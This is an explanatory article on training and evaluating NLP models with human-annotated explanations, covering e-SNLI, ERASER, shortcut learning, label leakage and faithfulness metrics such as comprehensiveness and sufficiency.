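# Training language models on human-annotated explanations: e-SNLI, ERASER and the problem of long documents

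## Labels, highlights and written explanations

A model trained on human-annotated explanations learns from people's reasons as well as their answers. An explanation is anything a person supplies to justify an input's label, such as highlighted words from the input or a written sentence. The two best-known resources are e-SNLI, a 2018 collection of sentence pairs with explanations, and ERASER, a benchmark that puts seven datasets with explanations into one format.

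Most text classifiers are trained without highlights or written explanations. In ordinary supervised classification, people give each training example one label, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The labels don't include the reasons for them. If a film review has the label "negative", for example, the model has to learn which features of the text go with that label.

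Much of the research uses a task called natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The SNLI corpus holds about 570,000 such pairs. Its labels record little, as a sample pair on the Stanford NLP Group's page for *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* shows. The premise describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. Three of the five annotators called the pair neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The corpus lists the pair as neutral. Nobody can tell from the data whether the annotators disagreed over "happy" or over "fairy".

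### One pair, annotated three ways

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to write the missing reasons for the labels in SNLI. In one example, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is that the adult is walking away "empty-handed".

| Annotation | For this pair |
|---|---|
| Label | Contradiction |
| Highlight | "holds" and "stick" in the premise, "empty-handed" in the hypothesis |
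| Written explanation | "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." |

The highlight in the table is one way to satisfy the e-SNLI rules, which required annotators to mark at least one word in each sentence when the pair was a contradiction.

A highlight consists of the words or sentences of the input that an annotator marks as supporting the label. It shows where the evidence is, but the reader has to work out how the pieces connect. The written explanation states the connection by adding a fact that neither sentence contains, namely that a person holding a stick is using a hand. Many papers call highlights "extractive rationales" and written explanations "free-text rationales" or "natural language explanations". In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) counted 65 datasets with highlights, written explanations or more structured explanations, such as chains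 of facts.

Highlights are easy to compare, because two people either marked the same word or did not. They fail when the label depends on something missing from the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a comment labelled as containing no personal attack. The absence of an insult justifies the label, but an annotator cannot highlight it. Neutral NLI pairs raise a similar difficulty. If the premise mentions a shirtless man in white shorts and the hypothesis describes him as running on the sidewalk, highlighting the words about running does not by itself show that the premise leaves open whether he is.

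Highlights also differ in how much of the evidence they cover. A sufficient highlight marks enough evidence to justify the label but may leave some unmarked. A comprehensive highlight marks all of it. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will not waste any more words on it. The quoted words are enough to justify the label "negative". A comprehensive highlight would also include the remark about wasting words, since a reader who saw only that remark would still guess that the review was negative.

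Researchers do not always agree on whether a dataset's highlights are comprehensive. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, list the e-SNLI highlights as more or less comprehensive by default. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree, and the annotation instructions support their view. For neutral pairs, workers could mark words only in the hypothesis, and for contradictions, one piece of evidence was enough.

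### How an explanation enters training

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. Auxiliary supervision is a training signal added to the labels, usually as a second term in the loss. Camburu and colleagues used this form:

L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

L_label measures the error in the predicted label, L_explanation measures the error in the model's explanation, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. When α is 1, the model is trained only on the labels.

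The same idea works with highlights, which researchers first used to train text classifiers in 2007. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes a simple way to turn highlights into numbers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) gets a 1 if the annotator highlighted it and a 0 if not. In the stick pair, "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" would get a 1 and "black" a 0. During training, these numbers guide the model's attention, the weights that set how much each token counts. At test time, the model receives only the two sentences.

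Researchers hope that training on explanations will make a model rely less on shortcuts and so generalise better, including to text unlike its training data. They also hope the explanations will let people see why a model makes its decisions.

### Shortcuts, and what a hypothesis gives away

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from many areas. Image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because cows usually appeared with grass in the training pictures. Another model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that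 hospital's pneumonia rate.

Ordinary testing does not catch this because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a misleading pattern in the first also appears in the second. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned position instead of shape.

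SNLI also contains shortcuts, which come from the way crowd workers wrote it. Each worker saw an image caption and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly without seeing the premises, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Inference requires comparing the hypothesis with the premise, so the classifier must have learned something else.

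The workers' habits probably account for most of this. They often contradicted a caption by writing "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. They wrote entailed sentences by generalising, so that a dog became an animal and a beach became "outdoors". For neutral sentences they added a purpose or a detail such as "tall" or "sad", and these hypotheses tended to be longer. The example in the instructions may have encouraged these habits, since its entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors and its neutral one contained a purpose clause.

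Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models that read both sentences, on two parts of the test set. The best model scored 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the pairs it had got wrong. The first group therefore inflated the model's overall score of 86.5%. The 72.7% is still evidence that the model used some information from the premise, because the hypothesis-only classifier scored zero on those pairs by definition.

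Removing the easy pairs is a poor remedy. If a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue that the pair is not a contradiction. The easy pairs are also correct examples of inference, and a model should learn, for instance, that a dog is an animal. Explanations are an alternative, at least in principle. A model could get the stick pair right by learning that hypotheses containing "empty-handed" tend to be contradictions. A highlight on "holds a stick" adds some training signal in favor of checking the premise.

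The problem persisted after 2018. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that BERT, a widely used language model, scored 72% on SNLI when given only the hypothesis. The same classifier scored 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, so replacing the crowd workers with a language model did not remove the clues.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports a different test, on large language models and smaller fine-tuned ones. The researchers removed the nouns from NLI pairs, and with them much of the content. Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a set whose writers tried to fool models. Memory of the test data does not seem to explain the difference, because all eight large language models again kept more of their performance on pairs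 in the MultiNLI style when tested on 368 newly written pairs that no model could have seen. It is still unclear whether reasoning models in general escape this pattern.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Shortcuts are also a reason to want to see why a model makes its decisions. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that separated documents about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. Close inspection showed that it relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a flaw that its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

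An explanation helps with such discoveries only if it is true of the model, and a convincing explanation may not be. Plausibility is how convincing people find a model's explanation, or how closely it matches what they would mark themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

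*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from e-SNLI. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. The language model Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, explaining that the man might be sweeping indoors. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model switched to entailment with a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

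Siegel and colleagues count the second explanation as unfaithful because it never mentions the colour of the building, which was the only thing that had changed. The man was sweeping in both versions. Most readers would still accept the explanation, and entailment is also the label in the dataset. Across the 75 models they tested, the larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful on every measure they used.

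A model trained to reproduce human explanations will tend to write explanations that people accept. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that training does not guarantee faithfulness, and people cannot supply examples of faithful explanations because they do not know how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) still treat plausibility and faithfulness as the two main criteria for judging explanations of language models, and they consider the tension between the two greater in language models than in simpler systems.

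One design tries to tie the label to the highlighted text by dividing the model into an extractor, which selects text from the input, and a predictor, which receives only that text and predicts the label from it. This prevents the predictor from relying on the rest of the input, but the selected text does not show why the extractor chose it or how the predictor used it.

A problem specific to written explanations is label leakage, in which an explanation's form or wording gives away the label, rather than the evidence it cites. Some e-SNLI workers explained neutral pairs with the template "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Anyone who knows this template can name the label without considering the evidence. Camburu and colleagues filtered out explanations of this type and had workers write new ones.

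### Why length matters

The stick pair needs one line of explanation, and most e-SNLI pairs are about as short. *Reading Why* (2026) reports that the median test pair has 23 tokens. An annotator can take in a pair that short at a glance and is unlikely to miss much.

One of the ERASER datasets consists of full articles on randomised clinical trials, with questions about whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The articles average 4,761 tokens. In the training data, the highlights cover 1.34% of an article, or roughly 64 tokens, compared with 27.3% of the text in e-SNLI. These highlights leave out some of the relevant evidence. When DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals to mark everything relevant in a sample of articles, the highlights in the validation portion covered 4.47% of the text, with about five separate passages for each question.

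Court judgments spread their evidence in a similar way. Wiegreffe and Marasović list a dataset of about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which the task is to predict the alleged violations and the highlights are whole paragraphs. A case may involve several complaints, each resting on different facts. An annotator who stops at the first adequate paragraph has justified the label with a sufficient highlight. But if training then assigns 0 to every unmarked token, it teaches the model to disregard the evidence the annotator left unmarked.

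## How e-SNLI was collected and what its first models learned

Camburu and colleagues collected e-SNLI on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the pair's existing SNLI label, which had been decided by majority vote, and explained why that label applied. Workers may therefore have justified labels they disagreed with. For example, a worker who received the pair about the woman in the fairy costume would have had to explain why it was neutral, even if they thought it was an entailment. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with two later NLI datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, in which the same person picks a label and explains it.

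### Highlighting first, then writing

Workers first highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using those words. The rules for highlighting depended on the label.

| Label | Highlights in the premise | Highlights in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word | Optional |
| Contradiction | At least one word | At least one word |
| Neutral | Not allowed | At least one word |

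The rule for neutral pairs was meant to prevent a common mistake. Camburu reports in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), that workers tended to look for details in the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, when they should have looked for details in the hypothesis that were missing from the premise. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a yellow swing with a dark-haired woman behind, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The colour of the swing is irrelevant. The pair is neutral because the woman may not be a mother and the child may not be her daughter.

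The instructions also encouraged workers to focus on what was not obvious and to skip words that both sentences shared. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that some highlights are unconvincing as a result. If the premise is that a man "leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is that he is touching a truck, a worker following these instructions would highlight the leaning and the touching but not the truck.

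Checks in the browser stopped workers from submitting the worst explanations. An explanation needed at least three tokens and could not be a copy of either sentence. It had to contain at least half of the highlighted words, which kept it on topic without forcing the worker into bad grammar. It also needed other words to link the highlighted ones. Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that made sense on their own. For example, they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to a bare statement that the premise leaves the knitters' sex open.

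After collection, Camburu and colleagues searched the whole dataset for the uninformative templates mentioned earlier. They list dozens, including "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment and "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradiction. They replaced any explanation fewer than ten character edits away from a template, which was 11% of the dataset. But the filter compared each explanation with a template containing the entire premise or hypothesis, so a worker who shortened the sentences could keep the empty phrasing and still pass.

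The finished dataset has one explanation for each of its 549,367 training pairs and three for each of the 9,842 validation pairs and 9,824 test pairs, according to *Reading Why*. The 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403, so the work was very unevenly spread. These figures imply that an explanation picked at random came, on average, from somebody who wrote nearly 2,000. Hong and colleagues point out that e-SNLI has no annotator identifiers, so nobody can check how far a model has picked up the habits of a few prolific writers.

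Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, from 0 for incorrect to 1 for correct. An explanation that gave only one of the three arguments it needed scored a third. The error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% on entailment, 9.38% on contradiction and 7.26% on neutral pairs.

Entailment did worst partly because the standard was higher. One conflict is enough to make a pair a contradiction, and one unsupported detail is enough to make it neutral, but entailment requires the premise to support every part of the hypothesis. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often stopped after one argument. Many entailed hypotheses also nearly repeat the premise, so workers just paraphrased one of the sentences. Camburu counted these paraphrases as errors but conceded in the thesis that such pairs had nothing salient to explain.

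### Predicting the label, then explaining it

The first models trained on e-SNLI were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and were standard before today's language models. Camburu and colleagues started from InferSent, a network that turns the premise into a list of 4,096 numbers, u, and the hypothesis into another, v. It then combines them:

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

The third part is the difference between the two lists at each position, and the fourth is their product at each position. A classifier uses f to predict the label. The researchers added a decoder, a second network that also uses f and generates an explanation one word at a time. The decoder's first input is the label, which is the correct one during training and the classifier's prediction at test time.

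The classifier and decoder train together on the joint loss shown earlier, which weights the label term by α and the explanation term by 1 − α. Both terms are negative log-likelihoods, which means that they grow as the model gives a lower probability to the right answer. For the label there is one answer. For the explanation there is one for every word, and the losses add up:

L_explanation = −Σ log p(word t | earlier words, f, label)

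This makes the second term far larger. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, L_label is about 0.22. The explanation of the stick pair has 11 words. On the test set, the model is on average as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 10.58 equally likely words, and at that rate L_explanation would be about 26. The weight α is meant to correct for this imbalance. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the highest label accuracy on the validation pairs. With that weight, the two terms in this example are still about 0.13 and 10.4.

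In 2018, this joint model labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, against 84.01% for the same network trained without explanations. Both figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25 points, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. Camburu and colleagues welcomed the result because the model now produced explanations without losing accuracy. However, training on half a million explanations did not make its labels more accurate.

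The explanations were harder to score. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and phrases that a generated text shares with texts written by people. The joint model scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 the researchers got when they scored one human explanation against the other two for the same pair. BLEU did not show that the model's explanations were plainly worse than the human ones, so the researchers read the model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs themselves. The model had labelled 80 of these pairs correctly, and 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

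An explanation is "correct" here if it is a valid argument for the right label. Camburu's thesis distinguishes this from faithfulness and notes that the decoder has no access to the classifier's inner workings.

### Explaining first, then predicting the label

Camburu and colleagues then reversed the order. One network generated an explanation from the two sentences without access to the label, and a separate classifier predicted the label from that explanation alone. They built one version with a plain decoder and another whose decoder had attention over the words of both sentences.

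| Model | Label accuracy | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | – | – |
| Label, then explanation | 83.96% | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.59% | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.71% | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The last column covers those of the first 100 pairs that each model labelled correctly. The best explain-first model was a little over two points less accurate but produced correct explanations almost twice as often.

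The models differed in more than whether they explained before choosing a label. The researchers chose the joint model's settings for label accuracy and the explain-first models' settings for the quality of their text. The joint model also had no attention, and attention alone accounts for the rise from 49.80% to 64.27% between the two explain-first models. Each percentage is based on about 80 explanations from a single training run, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. The gap between the joint model and the explain-first model with attention is too wide to be chance, but the experiment does not show how much of it comes from explaining first.

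In one test pair, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. SNLI labels this an entailment. The joint model predicted neutral, and its explanation began "Just because the men are in the middle of a street", a phrasing the template filter was meant to remove. The plain explain-first model predicted the correct label, but its explanation, "three young men are people", scored only one third because it left out the hoods and the posing.

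### What an explanation gives away

Splitting the task in two only works if the explanation alone is enough to identify the label, which isn't true of every explanation. "A woman is a person" could explain why "A woman is in the park" entails that a person is there, or why it contradicts the claim that nobody is. In e-SNLI, though, the wording nearly always indicates the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the human explanations alone, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test pairs, almost 13 points better than the models that read the premise and hypothesis.

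The figure helped justify the explain-first design, but it also points to label leakage. A model that has learned to write "just because" when its label is neutral, and "implies" when its label is entailment, can produce text that matches the label but contains no sound argument. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a similar estimate with T5, a pretrained language model. They found that about 97% of e-SNLI's human explanations allow a reader to guess the label without seeing the pair. For CoS-E, a set of explanations for common-sense questions, it was about 85%.

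These percentages overstate the problem if leakage means giving the label away through wording. They count every explanation from which a classifier can recover the label, and a good argument should make its conclusion clear. For example, an explanation might say that holding a stick means using one's hands, so the person is not empty-handed. A reader can infer a contradiction from that content. Hase and colleagues agree that leakage does not make an explanation bad. Hong and colleagues' analysis of the types of reasoning in e-SNLI suggests that some of the association between explanations and labels is natural, because explanations that point to missing information mostly belong to neutral pairs. Nobody has established how much of the 96.83% is due to wording and how much to content.

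Hase and colleagues tried to measure what an explanation adds beyond the leak. They trained a second model, the simulator, to guess the label in question under three conditions: from the pair alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator guesses correctly from the explanation alone. Within the leaking and the non-leaking group, they calculated how much the explanation improved the guesses of a simulator that could already see the pair:

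gain = accuracy(pair and explanation) − accuracy(pair alone)

The final score is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

With the human explanations for SNLI, the simulator was right 98.36% of the time, but the adjusted score was only 4.31 percentage points. The adjustment gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, which is a weakness when nearly all the explanations leak. At a leakage rate of 97%, the roughly 300 non-leaking pairs in the 9,824-pair test set would count for as much as all the others together. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that the averaging may not work when leakage is very frequent.

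People do not seem to mind leakage. Crowd workers in the same study rated SNLI explanations 3.21 out of 5 on average when the simulator could guess the label from the explanation alone, and 3.02 when it could not. Hase and colleagues suggest that models struggle to learn from human explanations partly because the leak is the easiest thing in them to learn.

The positions of the highlights also reveal information about the label, because of the collection rules. A pair with highlights only in the hypothesis must be neutral, since the other two labels required a highlighted word in the premise. A pair with highlights only in the premise must be an entailment, and a pair with highlights in both sentences is either an entailment or a contradiction. Training a model to reproduce the highlights therefore also teaches it to leave the premise unmarked whenever it predicts neutral.

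### Whether explanations are harder to fake

A classifier can label two thirds of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone. Camburu and colleagues argued that correct explanations would be much harder to produce without the premise. They tested this with two networks that saw only the hypothesis, one predicting labels and the other writing explanations. On the first 100 test pairs, 66 labels were correct, while the explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. They concluded that producing a correct explanation from shortcuts is about ten times harder than producing a correct label.

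The ratio exaggerates how much harder explanations are to get right without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would get about 34 of the 100 right, and there is no comparable way to guess an explanation. A correct explanation also usually has to mention something in the premise. The network could not have written that the adult was holding a stick, because the stick appears only in the premise, which it never saw. The experiment shows that a model needs the premise to write a correct explanation. But a model that sees both sentences could still take its label from a shortcut and then compose a suitable explanation from their words.

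The joint model's results fit that worry. It got 80 labels right on the same 100 pairs, but its explanations for those 80 earned about 28 points out of a possible 80. This supports part of the original argument, since reading the explanations exposed a weakness that label accuracy had hidden. It gives much less support to the hope that training on explanations removes the weakness.

The NeurIPS reviewers of the draft by Camburu and colleagues, published in 2018, had doubts of this kind. One asked why nearly all the generated explanations fitted the predicted labels when only about a third were correct. This reviewer suspected that the joint model was explaining after the fact, with no real incentive to be right. The reviewer also objected to the evaluation, arguing that if BLEU is useless, researchers have to read two models' output to compare them, which "doesn't seem like a sustainable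 way" to make progress. After the authors' reply, the reviewer called the work a decent contribution but still saw the evaluation as a bottleneck.

Scoring explanations by hand is not consistent either. In one test pair, the premise describes a doctor and "her" assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. The researchers gave full marks to the joint model's explanation, "A man is not a woman", although the premise does not say whether the assistant is a man. They gave zero to another model's explanation that one cannot look and eat simultaneously.

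A second reviewer thought the results were "better seen as negative rather than positive evidence", because most of the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. This reviewer also questioned the choice of SNLI, given its known shortcuts, and suggested MultiNLI, which is less affected by them. If explanations follow label-specific templates, training on them might reinforce the stylistic clues in SNLI. The 96.83% figure makes that a reasonable concern, but the paper didn't test it.

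### Sentence representations and other datasets

Two further experiments tested for benefits outside SNLI. In the first, the researchers fed the unchanged output of the joint model's sentence encoder into simple classifiers for ten other tasks, such as judging film reviews and recognising paraphrases. They compared this encoder with the one trained on labels alone. As a control, they trained another encoder with a decoder that reproduced the premise and hypothesis, to check whether any extra writing task would have helped.

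The encoder trained with explanations was significantly better on four of the ten tasks and significantly worse on one. The control was worse on six and better on two, so the benefit did not come from simply adding a decoder. Accuracy on opinion polarity rose only from 88.46% to 88.78%, and the correlation with human judgements of how closely two sentences are related rose only from 0.887 to 0.890. Explanations hurt accuracy by 0.32 points on the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The evidence favours an improvement in the representations, but one too small to matter for most uses.

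The second experiment tested the joint model, without further training, on NLI pairs from other sources. On MultiNLI it scored 57.16%, against 57% for the model trained without explanations. On SICK-E, a smaller set of simpler sentences, the scores were 53.54% and 53.27%. Both differences are well within the variation between runs. The MultiNLI scores are also low. Gururangan and colleagues got 53.9% on one of the two MultiNLI test sets with a classifier that was trained on MultiNLI but given only the hypotheses.

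The explanations did worse than the labels. Among the correctly labelled pairs in the first 100 of each dataset, 30.64% of the explanations were correct on SICK-E and 1.92% on MultiNLI. The wrong explanations on SICK-E were still generally true statements about the topic, while most of those on MultiNLI were nonsense or off-topic. The paper's abstract lists transfer to other datasets among the uses of e-SNLI. Two years later, Camburu's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* concluded more cautiously that the experiment does not show explanations to be useful for transfer.

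Studies disagree on whether e-SNLI's explanations improve accuracy and robustness. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) cites two that found improvements and three, including the original e-SNLI paper, that did not. The explanations also add little when a few of them are included in a language model's prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), four models averaged 0.726 on e-SNLI with human explanations attached to randomly chosen examples, and 0.724 with examples that had none.

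The sharp drop in explanation quality on MultiNLI, however, seems to come from the limits of the 2018 network. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained two pretrained language models on e-SNLI and asked people to rate their explanations for correctly labelled pairs from three datasets the models had not been trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1, T5-Large averaged 0.678 after training on all of e-SNLI. OLMo-7B averaged 0.643 after training on only 128 examples of each label, but 0.408 after training on the full dataset, perhaps because so much training on one narrow kind of text made it lose more general skills. Ratings were lowest on the dataset with the longest premises, news articles averaging 361 words, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the length may be the cause.

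## ERASER's seven datasets and its scores for explanations

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2020. They built it around explanations that a program can score, whereas people had to read the explanations that e-SNLI models wrote in order to judge them. Before ERASER, research groups had used different datasets and measures, which made their methods hard to compare.

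ERASER standardised the data format, the split into training, validation and test sets, and the scores. Its explanations are all highlights. Two of its datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E, also have written explanations, but DeYoung and colleagues left these out because they wanted to study explanations taken from the input. The scores would not work on written explanations, because they are computed either by comparing the tokens a model marked with the tokens a person marked, or by deleting the marked tokens and running the model again.

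### Seven datasets in one format

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average tokens | Unit marked (average tokens) | Annotator agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 7,958 | 4,761 | Passage (39) | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 6,363 | 3,583 | Passage (110) | 0.62 |
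| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 | Phrase (8) | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 97,957 | 327 | Sentence (31) | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question is true | 24,029 | 303 | Sentence (22) | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 8,733 | 28 | Phrase (7) | 0.62 |
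| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 549,309 | 16 | Word or two (2) | 0.74 |

ERASER stores the premise and the hypothesis as separate documents. This is probably why the e-SNLI average of 16 tokens is lower than the median of 23 for a whole pair.

DeYoung and colleagues changed some of the tasks while preparing the data. BoolQ originally paired each question with a short passage, but nobody had kept the articles the passages came from, so the researchers searched for each passage in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They made the whole article the input and treated the passage as the highlight. In FEVER, they dropped claims that the text neither supports nor refutes, along with any claim whose evidence came from more than one document. ERASER's version of FEVER is therefore a poor test of how well models handle evidence spread across documents.

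The last column shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeYoung and colleagues call the agreement high on all the datasets, but some of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own marks. Comparing two annotators directly would probably give lower values. The 0.85 for FEVER comes from only 24 documents. Evidence Inference, which has the longest texts, has no figure because only one medical professional marked each article. DeYoung and colleagues expected such experts to agree but did not check.

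### Comparing a model's highlights with people's

ERASER has three scores for plausibility. The first measures overlap. If M is the set of tokens in the model's highlight and H is the set in the human one, the intersection over union is:

IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

A model's highlight counts as a match if its IoU with any human highlight is above 0.5. Suppose the model marks 6 tokens, including all 4 that a person marked. The union has 6 tokens, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67, and the highlight is a match. If they share only 3 tokens, the union has 7, so the IoU is 0.43 and there is no match. The benchmark combines the matches across the dataset into an F1 score.

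Token F1 is more forgiving because it gives credit for each token. Precision is the share of the model's tokens that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's tokens that the model found:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With 4 shared tokens, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. With 3 shared tokens, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.60. With one fewer shared token, the model loses the whole match on the first score, but this score falls by only 0.20.

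Many models give every token an importance score instead of choosing a definite set of tokens. ERASER evaluates these scores with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The calculation starts with only the highest-scoring token, then lowers the cut-off step by step and records precision and recall each time. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, while a random ranking has an area close to the share of tokens that people marked, which is very low when the highlights are a tiny part of a long document.

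### Deleting the highlight

The two faithfulness scores measure how the model's output changes when part of the text is removed. Let m(x) be the probability that the model, given text x, assigns to the label it predicted from the full text, and let r be the highlight.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is negative. With the highlight removed its confidence is 0.30, and with only the highlight it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means those words were nearly enough by themselves. Some later papers reverse its sign. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model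 became more confident when the highlighted words were removed.

These scores measure how the model's confidence changes, whereas a human highlight is sufficient or comprehensive if the person marked enough evidence.

A highlight can do well on one score and badly on the other. In the "extraordinarily horrendous" review, those two words alone might be enough for a confident prediction, so sufficiency would be close to 0, which is good. But if the model could reach the same answer from the rest of the review, deleting them would change little, so comprehensiveness would also be low, which is bad. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between the scores should depend on what the explanation is for,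 such as telling a rejected applicant why a bank refused a loan.

When a model gives every token an importance score, someone has to decide how many tokens count as the highlight. ERASER tries the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averages the results:

average comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ [m(x) − m(x without r_k)], for k = 0 to |B|

B is the set of five percentages, and r_k contains the top tokens up to the k-th percentage. The k = 0 term is zero because no tokens have been deleted. If confidence falls by 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70 at the five percentages, the total is 1.80 and the average is 1.80/6 = 0.30. DeYoung and colleagues average sufficiency in the same way.

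### Results for models that score every token

DeYoung and colleagues trained one such model for each dataset and ranked the input tokens using attention weights, gradients and LIME. Gradients measure how much the prediction changes when a token's representation changes slightly. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the predictions. They also ranked the tokens at random ten times as a baseline. They did not calculate faithfulness scores for models that select text first and then predict from it, because the predictor in those models receives only the selected text.

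Each cell below gives the results for attention, LIME and random ranking, in that order.

| Dataset | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 / 0.014 / 0.014 | −0.002 / 0.006 / −0.001 | −0.023 / −0.128 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 / 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.028 / 0.000 | 0.022 / −0.154 / 0.005 |
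| Movie Reviews | 0.417 / 0.280 / 0.259 | 0.129 / 0.187 / 0.058 | 0.097 / 0.093 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.235 / 0.291 / 0.244 | 0.037 / 0.212 / 0.034 | 0.122 / 0.014 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 / 0.208 / 0.186 | 0.036 / 0.213 / 0.029 | 0.052 / −0.079 / 0.081 |
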